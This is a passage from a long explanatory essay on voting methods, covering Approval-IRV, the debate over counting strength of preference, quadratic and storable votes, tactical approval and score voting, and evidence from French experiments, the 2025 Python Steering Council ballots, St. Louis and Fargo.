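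C is eliminated first, then D, and A beats B by four to three. An older method, which Delemazure and Peters call Split-IRV, divides one vote among the candidates tied at the top of a ballot. A would then get only half a vote from Voter 1 and a third from Voter 2, so A would be eliminated first and B would win.

If voters put every candidate they approve in first place and the rest below, Approval-IRV elects the same candidate as approval voting. If nobody ranks candidates equally, it is ordinary IRV. A voter can therefore choose between ranking a second choice level with a favourite, which can help defeat the favourite, and ranking the second choice lower, which keeps IRV's protection against that.

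Equal ranks can also help voters who would otherwise have to rank someone else above their favourite to get a better result. Suppose 32% of voters prefer Ann to Bob to Cora, 33% prefer Cora to Ann to Bob, and 35% prefer Bob to Cora to Ann. Under IRV, Ann is eliminated first and Bob beats Cora, although Cora's supporters prefer Ann to Bob. A few of them could prevent this by ranking Ann above Cora. Under Approval-IRV, Cora supporters making up 2% of the electorate need only rank Ann equal with Cora. Ann then has 34% to Cora's 33%, so Cora is eliminated and Ann beats Bob by 65% to 35%.

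Equal ranks can also show strength of preference, if voters use them for candidates they like almost equally. In the 51–49 election, suppose each voter ranks B equal first with their favourite when B is a good compromise, and second when B is a poor one. Approval-IRV then elects B in the first case and A in the second, as approval voting does. But voters who rank B equal first no longer show whether they prefer their favourite to B.

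Delemazure and Peters studied rules that repeatedly eliminate the candidate with the lowest score, where a ballot's scores depend only on the candidates' ranks and how many share each rank. With at least four candidates, they proved that Approval-IRV is the only such rule with both of these properties:

- Adding a near-copy of a candidate, whom every voter ranks next to or level with the original, doesn't change the result, except that one copy may win instead of another.
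- If a majority of voters all put the same candidate in first place, alone or with others, the winner is someone whom at least one of those voters put first.

The second property has a short proof. If the shared favourite is eliminated, that candidate has the lowest total despite having votes from more than half the electorate, so every other remaining candidate must also have a majority. Any two majorities overlap, so each of these candidates was in first place on at least one of the favourite's ballots.

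Approval-IRV is also the only rule of this kind that both matches IRV when there are no ties and never makes a winner lose because voters move that candidate up to share the rank above. It can still make a winner lose if voters instead move the candidate above a rival, and, like IRV, it can eliminate a Condorcet winner. Delemazure expects some people to feel, mistakenly in his view, that a voter who ranks several candidates first gets extra votes.

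Some voters already submit ballots with equal ranks, by mistake or otherwise. Delemazure and Peters found equal ranks on 899 of the 206,117 ballots (0.4%) in San Francisco's 2019 mayoral election. The rules didn't allow equal ranks, so we can't tell from this how many voters would use them if they could.

For his thesis, Delemazure tested Approval-IRV on rankings from online experiments during the 2017 and 2022 French presidential elections and from elections in Meath and Dublin West, Ireland, in 2002. He kept only the complete rankings and tossed a weighted coin to decide whether to tie each pair of neighbouring candidates. For each probability of a tie, he repeated this on 10,000 samples from each set of rankings.

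In all four sets, Approval-IRV elected the Condorcet winner of the original rankings more often than Split-IRV did. Its winners also tended to have slightly higher Borda scores, while Split-IRV chose the same winner as ordinary IRV more often. In the 2022 French data, IRV elected Macron in 68% of samples, and the Borda count elected the Green candidate, Yannick Jadot, in 82%. As Delemazure added ties, Approval-IRV switched from Macron to Jadot when the probability of a tie reached about 0.4, and Split-IRV did so at about 0.6.

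The coin tosses were unrelated to how much voters liked the candidates, so these tests can't show whether real voters' ties would reveal strength of preference. Delemazure addressed that question more directly in simulations that placed voters and candidates at random points on a line or in a square, where voters preferred candidates nearer to them. When voters tied candidates at similar distances, the winner's average distance from the electorate fell almost to the minimum possible. Random ties also reduced it significantly, so part of the improvement came from counting more than one candidate per ballot.

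## The case against counting strength of preference

Several of the ballots described so far collect information about strength of preference, but the count ignores most of it. Sceptics see no loss in this, because they think an election should settle which candidate more voters prefer, regardless of how strongly they feel. Some say that nobody can compare one person's strength of feeling with another's. Others allow the comparison but think giving strong feelings extra weight would violate political equality. A third group doubts the scores themselves, since voters can give a high score without feeling strongly.

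### Adding one voter's 8 to another's 5

In 1932 the economist Lionel Robbins argued that introspection can't show one person what is going on in another's mind, so there is no way to compare two people's satisfactions. Kenneth Arrow took the same position in 1951, writing that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", although he later became more favorable to rating scales. On this view, adding one voter's 8 to another's 5 is like adding lengths measured in unknown units. Rankings avoid this problem because a count of 51 voters who prefer A to B is the same whatever units each voter uses.

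Taken strictly, the argument rules out much more than score voting. According to a Mises Wire article, the Austrian economists Ludwig von Mises and Murray Rothbard concluded that we also cannot say a dollar does more for a poor man than for Jeff Bezos. The article adds that Robbins did not dismiss such comparisons as meaningless. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1938, reprinted in 1997), he called the practical implications of the dispute "very slender" and objected only to presenting the comparisons as science. *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) quotes his view that the assumption that people have an equal capacity for satisfaction rested on "ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration".

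Advocates of ratings may therefore need only an ethical principle. A fixed scale gives every voter the same range, with 0 for the worst candidate and 10 for the best, just as every voter gets one ballot. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) defended this principle with axioms in *Relative Utilitarianism*. Relative utilitarianism scales each person's utilities so that the worst option is 0 and the best is 1, and then adds them up. They weakened Arrow's conditions, chiefly by dropping the part of his independence condition that requires society to ignore intensity, and proved that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the weakened conditions. To support this change, they also quote the argument that one can't say that one person prefers x to y more strongly than another prefers y to x without seeing how each of them compares x and y with other options.

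Karni and Weymark derive the same rule in a way that is easier to follow. They measure strength of preference with gambles. Suppose a voter ranks A first, B second and C last, and would be equally happy with B for certain or with an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of C. If A's utility is set at 1 and C's at 0, B's is 0.8, and the voter's preference for A over B has a strength of 0.2.

The next condition is called impartiality. It requires society to be indifferent between two options when two people have opposite, equally strong preferences and everyone else is indifferent. An earlier theorem by the economist John Harsanyi shows that, under some standard assumptions about gambles and unanimous preferences, society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Suppose the two people's preferences both have a strength of 0.2, and their weights are w₁ and w₂. Society is indifferent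 only if w₁ × 0.2 = w₂ × 0.2, so the weights must be equal. The same argument applies to any other pair, so everyone must have the same weight.

Karni and Weymark acknowledge that their rule treats people as equally capable of well-being "even if they do not" have equal capacities. They also ask why strength shouldn't be measured by, say, the square root of the difference in probability, and they call their own answers contentious. Their axioms replace a question of fact that may have no answer with a question about fairness, so they don't refute Robbins. Equal range is a reasonable answer to the fairness question, particularly for someone who already believes in equal votes.

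In *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, Lehtinen argues that comparisons of utility between people are legitimate in voting theory. But Lehtinen uses them to judge how well voting rules work. A theorist can do that with invented electorates, without asking any voter for a number, and could conclude that some ranked method works best.

### What equal range costs

Suppose 51 voters rate A at 6 and B at 5, while 49 rate A at 0 and B at 10. Assume for now that a point means the same to everyone.

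| | The 51 voters' ratings of A, B | The 49 voters' ratings of A, B | Totals for A, B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ratings | 6, 5 | 0, 10 | 306, 745 | B |
| Every voter uses the full scale | 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 510, 490 | A |

Suppose 51 voters slightly prefer A and 49 strongly prefer B. Their raw ratings favour B by a very wide margin. But if every voter stretches their ratings to the full scale, the slight preferences count as much as the strong ones, and A wins by 51 voters to 49. A would also win under approval voting or any sensible count of rankings.

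If every voter's scores span the same range, score voting between two candidates becomes majority rule. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2018), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, scale every voter's utilities from 0 to 1 and note that a majority vote between two candidates then always maximizes the total. They admit that the scaling is "arguably ad hoc", but add that asking people to score candidates from 0 to 1 doesn't make sense without some such instruction. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Hamlin remarked that the voting method doesn't matter so much with only two candidates. That is true if voters use the full scale, but the method can matter a great deal with raw ratings.

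As in the 60–40 election, adding a candidate whom everyone rates at 0 can change the winner. If such a candidate, C, joins this race, the 51 voters' stretched ratings become 10 for A, about 8.3 for B and 0 for C, and B wins by 915 to 510. A's supporters can now show that they don't much mind whether A or B wins, but only because C is there for comparison. B's party would therefore have a reason to encourage someone like C to run.

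Even with three candidates, ratings stretched to fill the scale don't show how much the election matters to a voter. A voter whose home depends on the result might have utilities of 10, 8 and 0, while one who will barely notice who wins has utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0. On a 0 to 10 scale, both write 10, 8 and 0. Their ballots record the relative sizes of each voter's gaps between candidates, but not how large those gaps are compared with anyone else's. That should suit those who follow Robbins in rejecting comparisons of utility between people, but it is a serious limitation for anyone who wants score voting to protect people with the most at stake.

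### Should a passionate minority win?

Someone can believe the 49 care more than the 51 and still think A should win. *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory* (Kendall and Carey, 1968) introduces the dispute with two married couples deciding how to spend an evening. Three of the four have only mild preferences among bridge, a film, chamber music and conversation. The fourth, Mr. Smith, is tired, has been listening to chamber music all afternoon, and very strongly wants them to sit and chat. Some theorists find it obvious that he should have his way.

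Kendall and Carey had in mind Robert Dahl, whose *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956) made intensity a standard problem in political science. In a passage they quote, Dahl wrote that even people who normally accept majority rule might find it "intolerable" for a bare majority with a slight preference to defeat a bare minority with a very strong one. He didn't share Robbins's reservations about comparing people's feelings, and held that we "must guess intelligently" about how strongly others feel.

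But Dahl saw no practical way to build this into the rules. *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* (Casella and Sanchez, 2017) gives his reasons: intensity is hard to observe, it is hard to decide when a minority's feelings are strong enough to prevail, and American constitutional rules have other aims. The Senate, for instance, gives every state two seats, which helps residents of small states whether or not they care about an issue. According to Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of graduate students' reading notes, he concluded that "no solution to the intensity problem is possible through constitutional or procedural rules". He thought minorities were safer when citizens shared basic values, since disputes would then stay within limits that most people could accept.

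Kendall and Carey rejected the idea that intense preferences should prevail "just because they are intense". People may badly want to do something they ought not to do, like the man in their example who longs to abandon his family but goes home out of duty. They also doubted that polls asking people how strongly they agree measure anything useful to a political system. They argued that voters can hardly express even their own preferences through an election, and that asking them to anticipate how others will react to the result would overburden them. They preferred to leave that task to legislatures, and cited James Burnham's account of members of Congress learning what people feel through letters, lunches and lecture trips.

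They think a well-made political system can do no more than let each side foresee how the other will react. By that standard they gave the American system an "A+" for the Civil War, because John C. Calhoun had warned the Senate in 1850 that the conflict over slavery could destroy the Union. The standard seems too low if a country can meet it so fully and still end up in a civil war. But the example does support their other point, because slaveholders felt very strongly about keeping slavery and that gave them no better claim to win.

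Sceptics can add that passionate minorities already do well between elections. The political scientist Seth Hill's book *Frustrated Majorities* (2022) explains that majorities lose on issues such as gun control and abortion because politicians who want to be elected respond to the voters who care most. If intensity already matters so much in lobbying and campaigning, equal votes may be the only way for people with milder opinions to get their full share of influence.

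The reply is that majority rule can give voters equal votes and still produce very unequal results. If the same 51 of 100 voters win every vote, the other 49 never get anything they want. The legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl call this the tyranny of the majority in *Voting Squared* (2015), and argue that remedies such as supermajority rules and judicially protected rights have misfired badly, for example by causing gridlock. Their argument is strongest for a permanent minority that faces many decisions, and weaker for a single election, because the 49 may win the next one.

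### One person, one vote

A cruder version of the equality objection is that approval and score voting violate "one person, one vote", because some voters mark five candidates and others only one. The US Supreme Court made the slogan famous in the 1960s, in cases about unequally sized electoral districts and similar arrangements that gave some citizens' votes more weight than others'. Approval voting doesn't do this, because every voter has the same options and no ballot can change the margin between two candidates by more than one vote.

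With approval or score ballots, any voter can also cancel out any other. In a race between A, B and C, a ballot that approves only C cancels one that approves A and B, because together they give each candidate one vote. Likewise, on a scale of 0 to 5, a ballot that scores the candidates 0, 1 and 5 cancels one that scores them 5, 4 and 0, because each candidate gets 5 points in total.

The objection has more force against score voting when voters don't use the full scale. With the raw ratings in the table, each of B's supporters changes the margin between A and B by ten points and each of A's supporters changes it by one, so it takes ten of A's supporters to cancel one of B's. Advocates can reply that A's supporters were free to write 10 and 0, but those ratings would not have been honest and would have hidden how much more strongly B's supporters felt. When some voters care more than others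 about the choice between two candidates, score voting can't measure that difference and also give every voter equal influence.

### Making strength cost something

On an ordinary rating ballot, a voter gives up no more by scoring a candidate 10 than by scoring them 6. Many economists would therefore pay little attention to voters' stated strength of preference unless voters had to give something up to express it.

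Money is the obvious thing for voters to give up to show how strongly they feel. Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanisms ask people what a decision is worth to them, then charge or pay them according to how their answers affect it, so that answering honestly is their best strategy. Casella and Sanchez point out that these schemes are vulnerable to collusion and bankruptcy, and that people may refuse to take part. A market in votes does worse. A vote is valuable only if it decides the result, and Casella and colleagues showed in 2012 that, in a large electorate, a competitive market followed by a majority vote leaves people worse off than a majority vote alone. Both approaches also tie political influence to wealth.

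The economist Alessandra Casella's storable votes instead give everyone the same number of votes to spread over several decisions, so using more on one leaves fewer for the rest. For referendums, Casella favours a simple version in which each voter casts a regular vote on every proposal and has one bonus vote to use on any of them. She limits it to one because, in a large electorate, a voter with several bonus votes would do best to put them all on the same proposal.

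In quadratic voting, casting n votes on an issue takes n² credits, so one vote takes 1 credit, two take 4 and ten take 100. Each further vote on the same issue takes more credits than the last, which discourages voters from spending all their credits on one issue.

Suppose voters are deciding two proposals, P and Q. P's supporters have 6 points of utility at stake on P and 8 on Q. P's opponents have 10 at stake on P and don't care about Q. With 100 credits each, P's supporters do best to cast six votes on P and eight on Q, which uses 36 + 64 = 100 credits, and P's opponents cast ten votes against P. The table gives the votes for and against P under four rules, assuming voters expect an extra vote to be equally useful on either proposal.

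| | 60 supporters, 40 opponents | 90 supporters, 10 opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Total utility at stake on P | 360 to 400 | 540 to 100 |
| Majority vote | 60 to 40, passes | 90 to 10, passes |
| 100 votes each, spent freely | 0 to 4,000, fails | 0 to 1,000, fails |
| One regular vote per proposal and one bonus vote | 60 to 80, fails | 90 to 20, passes |
| Quadratic voting with 100 credits | 360 to 400, fails | 540 to 100, passes |

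Majority voting gets the first case wrong because the 40 opponents have more at stake in total. If voters can distribute 100 votes freely, P's supporters put all of theirs on Q, and ten determined opponents can defeat the other 90. Storable votes avoid this because voters can't move their regular votes, and quadratic voting avoids it because each extra vote on the same issue uses more credits than the last. Under quadratic voting, the totals in this example match the utilities exactly.

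They match so neatly because I gave both groups of voters equal overall stakes.

If the opponents' utilities were a tenth as large, they would each have only 1 point at stake on P but would still cast ten votes each, because they have nothing else to spend their credits on. P would then fail by 400 votes to 360, although its supporters would have 360 points at stake and its opponents 40. A budget of credits gives every voter the same range across issues, much as a fixed scale does across candidates, so both hide how much more some voters have at stake than others. Casella and Sanchez add that an extra vote is unlikely to be equally useful on every issue, though voters may behave as if it were.

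### Storable and quadratic votes in practice

*An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, by Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, found that participants in a laboratory experiment cast more votes on decisions that mattered more to them. Participants didn't follow the best strategy exactly, but the total benefit was very close to what theory predicted.

Casella and Sanchez ran the most informative test with real political issues. In May 2016 they asked 647 Californians how they would vote on four measures being prepared for the state ballot, on bilingual education, immigration, teacher tenure and public borrowing. The participants also divided 100 points among the measures according to importance. About half then received a bonus vote. The others used a simplified form of quadratic voting, in which they could cast four votes worth 1 each, three worth 1.2, two worth 1.5 or one worth 2. An exact quadratic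 rule would make these weights 1, 1.15, 1.41 and 2. To give people a reason to choose carefully, the researchers promised $250 to an organization working for any measure that passed.

Storable votes and quadratic voting gave the same result as majority voting on all four measures. To see what might happen in other electorates, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 random samples from each group of participants. With the votes people actually cast, storable votes captured 29% of the benefit that majority voting missed, and quadratic voting captured 64%. Averaged over several assumptions about how people vote, the minority won at least once in roughly a third of the samples.

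These gains are uncertain. The differences in average benefit were not statistically significant. When the minority won, total benefit was lower than it would have been under majority voting in 28% of samples with storable votes and 36% with quadratic voting. In the group with bonus votes, opponents of the immigration measure outnumbered supporters 129 to 125, although supporters had assigned it more points in total. The bonus votes could have reversed this result, but they widened the opponents' lead to 181 to 170. Casella and Sanchez think this may have been noise, since it involved few people. Quadratic voters also concentrated their votes more than theory recommended, with 40% choosing the single heavy vote instead of 24%.

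The study also can't answer Robbins's objection, because it calculates benefit from the points participants assigned. Everyone had 100 points, so a person who cared deeply about all four measures counted the same as one who cared about none of them.

Quadratic voting has also been used outside experiments. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) describes a grant programme run by Optimism, a blockchain network, which used quadratic voting in its first round, average scores in its second and versions of the median in its third and fourth. According to the paper, voters can manipulate averages by submitting extreme values. In the form of quadratic voting it describes, a voter's power is the square root of the number of tokens they hold, so 10,000 tokens give ten times the power of 100, which reduces the advantage of wealth but doesn't remove it. A voter who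 can register more than once can also gain power by splitting tokens between accounts, since 100 tokens give 10 votes in one account but 20 when divided equally among four.

None of this transfers easily to electing a mayor. Storable votes need several decisions on the same ballot, and the theory behind both systems covers choices between two options, not races with three or more candidates. Approval and score ballots do involve a trade-off, because a voter who raises B's rating gives up some power to help A beat B. But a voter gives up nothing by moving a favourite up to 10 and the worst candidate down to 0, and a purely tactical voter in a large electorate has no reason to use the numbers in between.

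## Whether voters report strength of preference or vote tactically

Approval and score ballots can show strength of preference only if voters use them to report it. Many voters would rather influence the result, and the best way to do that depends partly on poll results.

### Why a tactical voter uses only the ends of the scale

A single ballot matters only when two candidates are nearly tied for first place. Let p(x,y) be the chance, as the voter sees it, that x and y are nearly tied, and let u(x) be the voter's utility if x wins. Suppose the voter scores the two candidates at v(x) and v(y). A bigger gap between the scores is more likely to make x win instead of y, which is worth u(x) − u(y) to the voter. If doubling the gap doubles that chance, the expected gain from this pair of candidates is proportional to:

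p(x,y) × (v(x) − v(y)) × (u(x) − u(y))

Adding up all the pairs and grouping the terms by candidate gives a simple total. Each candidate x contributes v(x) × G(x), where:

G(x) = the sum, over every rival y, of p(x,y) × (u(x) − u(y))

Weber's *Approval Voting* calls G(x) the voter's "prospective ranking" of x. G(x) doesn't depend on the scores, so each extra point for x changes the expected gain by the same amount. If G(x) is positive, the voter should give x the maximum score, and if it is negative, the minimum. No score in between does better, so score voting becomes approval voting, whether the scale runs to 5 or to 99.

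If the voter thinks every pair of candidates is equally likely to tie, G(x) is proportional to u(x) minus the voter's average utility across all candidates. The voter should therefore approve every candidate above that average, as voters did in most of the earlier examples.

Polls usually make some ties look more likely than others. Suppose a voter has utilities of 10, 6 and 0 for A, B and C. Only the relative chances of ties matter, so let p(A,B) be 0.08 and p(B,C) be 0.01. The expected gain from approving B is then G(B) = 0.08 × (6 − 10) + 0.01 × (6 − 0) = −0.26, so the voter should leave B unmarked. If the two chances are swapped, G(B) = 0.01 × (6 − 10) + 0.08 × (6 − 0) = 0.44, and the voter should approve B.

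The table gives the expected gain from three ballots on a scale of 0 to 5, with p(A,C) at 0.01 throughout.

| Scores for A, B, C | A is B's likelier rival | C is B's likelier rival |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 0, 0 | 2.10 | 0.70 |
| 5, 3, 0 (honest) | 1.32 | 2.02 |
| 5, 5, 0 | 0.80 | 2.90 |

The honest ballot is never the best or the worst of the three. A voter's distrust of the polls doesn't alone justify casting it. If the voter thinks the two situations are equally likely, the average gains are 1.40, 1.67 and 1.85, so giving B the full 5 points is still best.

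In a three-way race where the voter's first choice is worth 10 and last choice 0, the voter should approve B if B's utility is above this cutoff:

10 × p(A,B) / (p(A,B) + p(B,C))

The approval cutoff is about 8.9 when A is B's likelier rival and 1.1 when C is. A voter who rates B 2 and one who rates B 8 would both leave B unmarked in the first case and approve B in the second. Their ballots would change with the polls but would not show that one of them likes B four times as much as the other does.

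Brams and Fishburn showed that with more candidates, tactical voters may approve one candidate but not another they like more. Weber rules this out by assuming that if one candidate is twice as likely as another to be in a close race with one rival, the same is true for every other rival. The voter then approves everyone they value more than the average candidate, with stronger contenders counting for more in that average.

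### When everyone votes this way

Voters' expectations about which races will be close affect how they vote, and their votes affect which races are close. In *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, Myerson and Weber (1993) define a voting equilibrium as a situation in which voters act on their expectations and the result justifies those expectations. They prove that at least one always exists.

Weber gives an example with three groups. Thirty percent of voters have utilities of 10, 9 and 0 for A, B and C, another 30% have 9, 10 and 0, and 40% have 0, 0 and 10. Approval voting has three equilibria:

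- **A wins.** A gets 60%, C 40% and B 30%. B's supporters also mark A to stop C. A's supporters don't mark B, because if B gets close to winning, the rival is more likely to be A than C.
- **B wins.** The same thing happens with A and B exchanged.
- **All three tie at 40%.** A third of A's supporters and a third of B's mark both candidates. Voters think a tie between A and B is nine times as likely as a tie between either one and C, so for A's supporters G(B) is proportional to 9 × (9 − 10) + 1 × (9 − 0), which is zero. They have no reason to prefer either ballot.

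A's and B's supporters like their second choices equally in all three equilibria. But when A wins, every supporter of B marks A and no supporter of A marks B. A therefore gets twice as many approvals as B, although the two have the same total utility.

A rating scale would not prevent tactical voting. Núñez and Laslier (2014) proved in *Preference Intensity Representation* that, in large elections, two methods that add up points are strategically equivalent if their extreme ballots are the same apart from a change of scale, as they are for score and approval voting. If tactical voters are willing to give B 3 points out of 5, they must be indifferent among all possible scores for B. If 60% of them gave B 5 points instead and the other 40% gave 0, B's total would stay the same. Dhillon and Mertens, whose axioms support adding up scaled utilities, also expected voters to use only 0 and 1, except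 perhaps in very small groups.

### When the result does not apply

The result can fail in small electorates, where one extra point can matter much more than the next. In an example from Núñez and Laslier, seven voters score A, B and C from 0 to 2, and a random draw breaks ties. One voter has utilities of 0 for A, 6 for B and 1 for C, and gives B 2 points. The other six ballots give A 6 points, C 5, and B 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability.

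| Score for C | B had 2 or 3 points | B had 4 points | Voter's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A wins | A and B tie | 1 |
| 1 | A and C tie | A, B and C tie | 1.11 |
| 2 | C wins | C wins | 1 |

The middle score is best here because it keeps both B and C in contention. Núñez's *Overstating* adds that in small electorates extra grades still make little difference to which candidates can win.

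The argument also doesn't apply to STAR, whose runoff depends on which finalist each voter scored higher, not by how much. A STAR voter therefore has a reason to give different scores to any two candidates who might be finalists. This encourages voters to show their order of preference, but not to make the gaps between scores reflect how strong those preferences are.

The theory's most questionable assumption is that voters care only about who wins. If a voter has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding an election and would pay $1,000 to change the winner, wasting the ballot costs only a tenth of a cent in expected value. A mild preference for being honest could easily outweigh that. So the theory shows how to get the most influence from a score ballot, but not whether many people will vote that way.

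### Why tactical approvals may still show strength

Approvals can still reflect strength of preference if voters disagree about who can win. In *The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting*, Lehtinen (2008) simulated elections with three candidates and 2,001 voters. Each voter received a slightly inaccurate report of the candidates' support, used it to estimate how likely each close race was, and approved every candidate for whom the expected gain was positive.

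Lehtinen simulated elections in which some candidates were better liked as second choices than others. On a scale from 0 for a voter's last choice to 1 for the first, voters who ranked candidate X second gave X a utility between 0.5 and 1. The range was 0 to 0.5 for Y and 0 to 1 for Z. In one set of simulations, about 87% of the voters who ranked X second approved X, compared with 12% for Y and 50% for Z. Lehtinen calls this pattern "counterbalancing", because many voters approve a well-liked second choice and few approve a disliked one, even though all of them vote tactically.

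The above-average rule would have put every cutoff at 0.5, giving X 100% approval, Y 0% and Z 50%. The voters' average utilities were 0.75, 0.25 and 0.5, so the tactical approvals were closer to them than approvals under that rule would have been. Different beliefs about the race had spread out the cutoffs, as the argument that rounding errors cancel out requires.

In real elections, however, many voters see the same polls. Lehtinen found a similar problem when voters had information about which candidates others would sincerely approve, not just about others' first choices. Most of Y's supporters then realized that Y could not win and approved their second choice, whether they loved or barely tolerated that candidate. Their ballots no longer showed that X was a better second choice than Z.

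Lehtinen also tested voters who were far too confident in their information. They often treated every close race as impossible and marked only a favourite, which turned approval voting into ordinary single-choice voting. Lehtinen considers this much confidence unrealistic, since polls would justify an uncertainty about 15 times as large. Rounding very small probabilities to zero also contributed to the single-choice voting.

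### Tactical ranking

Later-no-harm makes it safe to add a second choice under IRV, but ranking a favourite first can still be risky. In a comment on Durning's article, Shentrup says his aunt would rank Joe Biden above her favourite, Elizabeth Warren, to stop Donald Trump. Under approval voting, she could mark both Biden and Warren.

In the 2022 special election in Alaska, some of Palin's supporters could have gotten a result they preferred by voting tactically. If 2,582 of the voters who ranked Palin first and Begich second had ranked Begich first, IRV would have eliminated Palin instead of Begich, and Begich would have beaten Peltola, those voters' last choice.

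The Borda count encourages another kind of dishonesty. In another of Weber's examples, a voter has utilities of 10, 5 and 0 for three candidates and expects the contest to be between the two they like better. The voter does best by ranking the worst candidate second, because this takes a point away from the favourite's main rival. An approval voter with the same opinions would mark only the favourite.

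Voters can base their rankings on polls as well as on their own preferences. According to Durning, work by James Green-Armytage found approval voting open to strategic manipulation many times more often than IRV. Such comparisons depend on which approval ballots count as honest, because a voter can approve more or fewer candidates without misstating any preference. IRV voters who rank a less-liked candidate first are misreporting their order of preference, but they need to do this only in some races, and they have to predict the order of elimination to know which ones. A ranking is therefore probably a more reliable record of order than an approval ballot is of strength, although a ranking doesn't record strength at all.

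### How French voters used different scales

An experiment during the first round of the 2012 French presidential election let voters rate the candidates on various scales. Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues invited around 5,000 voters in three cities, and 2,340 took part (*Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting*, 2013). The ratings had no effect on the real election, so participants had no practical reason to exaggerate.

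*How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2017) compared four scales: 0 or 1; −1, 0 or 1; 0, 1 or 2; and 0 to 20. Purely tactical voters would use only the ends of each scale, so all four would give the same results once rescaled to the same range. Voters who measured each candidate precisely and converted that measurement to the available scale would also produce equivalent averages, apart from rounding.

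The results fit neither description. Voters' orders of preference were consistent across the scales, but the scales were not equivalent. *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* attributes some of the differences to the "symbolic power" of negative grades, which affected some candidates more than others. A tactical voter would treat −1, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 2 as the same scale with different labels, but the participants seem to have cared what the numbers meant.

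Changing the label on the lowest grade from 0 to −1 can change how candidates compare, even when voters' opinions of them stay the same. This is evidence that voters don't only calculate tactically, and that a candidate's total isn't a neutral measure of strength of preference. *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting* (Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon, 2020) uses an experiment from the 2017 presidential election to study the effects of negative grades and longer scales.

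### The Python ballots

In December 2025, the core developers of the Python programming language, who had recently changed their voting method, used STAR to elect their Steering Council. Durbin (2025) reported that 74 of the 106 eligible voters rated the six candidates for five seats. The organizers published the anonymous ballots.

Peters (2025), in *Analyzing the 2025 SC election*, counted how many different ratings each voter used, treating blanks as 0:

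| Different ratings used | Two | Three | Four | Five | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballots | 12 | 9 | 22 | 16 | 15 |
| Share of the 74 | 16% | 12% | 30% | 22% | 20% |

More than four-fifths of the voters made distinctions that an approval ballot could not have recorded. Of the 444 ratings, including blanks, 237 (53%) were between 1 and 4. Only one voter gave 5 to a single candidate and left the rest blank. Several others gave most candidates 5 and one or two candidates 0, which looks like an attempt to stop those one or two from being elected. Peters points out that such a ballot may also be sincere.

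Voters were instructed to give their favourite 5 and their least favourite 0, but only 49 of the 74 (66.2%) used the full range. Eight voters' highest and lowest ratings were no more than two points apart, so they gave up at least 60% of their possible influence over the difference between two candidates' totals. None of the eight gave anyone less than 3. Peters thinks they liked all six candidates and felt it was wrong to give any of them a 0. *How to vote under STAR*, another discussion on the Python forum, suggests that some people compare the candidates with the best or worst imaginable candidate instead of with one another.

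The ballots are good evidence that some voters will use a whole scale when the result counts, but they don't show how the public would vote in a bitter contest. With five seats for six candidates, voters were effectively choosing whom to leave out, and Peters had spent time explaining STAR to them. He found almost no sign of rival factions in later posts of *Analyzing the 2025 SC election*. He had expected the runoff to encourage voters to use more of the scale than they would under plain score voting. The ballots fit that expectation, but separating the runoff's effect from the voters' honesty would require score ballots from the same voters.

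### How many voters mark only one candidate

Most of the evidence from public elections concerns how many candidates people support. Complete ballots have been published for only a few approval elections, so researchers often have to use a poll or the candidates' totals to estimate what share of voters supported only one candidate.

Approval totals set upper and lower limits on the share of voters who marked only one candidate, if everyone marked at least one and nobody marked all of them. In the 2021 mayoral primary in St. Louis, the four candidates received approvals from about 57%, 46%, 39% and 14% of voters, according to the official count, or 1.56 approvals per voter. If every voter who marked more than one candidate marked exactly two, then 56% marked two and 44% marked one. If they all marked three, then 28% marked three and 72% marked one. The official totals for the four-candidate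 primary in 2025 come to about 1.4 approvals per voter, which puts the single-candidate share between 60% and 80%.

| Election | Ballot | Candidates | Voters supporting only one | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French experiment, 2002 | Approval | 16 | About 11% | Ballots |
| Fargo mayor, 2022 | Approval | 7 | 60% | FairVote poll |
| St. Louis mayoral primary, 2021 | Approval | 4 | 44% to 72% | Official totals |
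| St. Louis mayoral primary, 2025 | Approval | 4 | 60% to 80% | Official totals |
| St. Louis council primaries, 2021 | Approval | 3 | About 90% | Durning's estimate |
| Alaska special election, 2022 | IRV | 3 | 30% | Ballot records |
| New York Democratic mayoral primary, 2021 | IRV | 13 | 13% | University study cited by Durning |

FairVote says that 71% of voters in American IRV elections rank more than one candidate, so 29% rank only one. Durning used FairVote's data to compare races of similar size and found that about 40% of voters ranked only one candidate in 13 four-candidate IRV races, and slightly fewer did in 17 three-candidate races. FairVote and Durning both favour ranked ballots, but the official totals from St. Louis also indicate that many approval voters approve only one candidate.

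Approval voters who mark only one candidate aren't necessarily being tactical. An IRV voter can rank a second choice they barely like, whereas an honest approval voter may leave that candidate unmarked. Suppose voters approve every candidate whose utility to them is above the average for all the candidates, and their utilities for the middle candidates are equally likely to fall anywhere between those for the best and the worst. They would then approve only one candidate half the time with three candidates and a sixth of the time with four. The rates of single approvals in St. Louis were well above that, but voters may have been tactical, had higher standards, or known little about the other candidates.

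About two-fifths of voters in the four-candidate IRV races also ranked only one candidate, although adding a second choice could not have hurt their first. Some approval voters presumably approve only one for similar non-tactical reasons.

### Fargo

Fargo's mayoral race in 2022 was the clearest American test of approval voting with one winner and no runoff. Voters marked an average of 1.5 of the seven candidates. If FairVote's poll is right that 60% marked only one candidate, the other 40% marked an average of 2.25.

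Some candidates encouraged single votes. Mayor Tim Mahoney, who won re-election, predicted that every candidate would tell supporters to "just vote once because that has more power as a vote." That advice is right for supporters who think their second choice is their favourite's main rival, but it can help elect a candidate they dislike if that candidate is the bigger threat.

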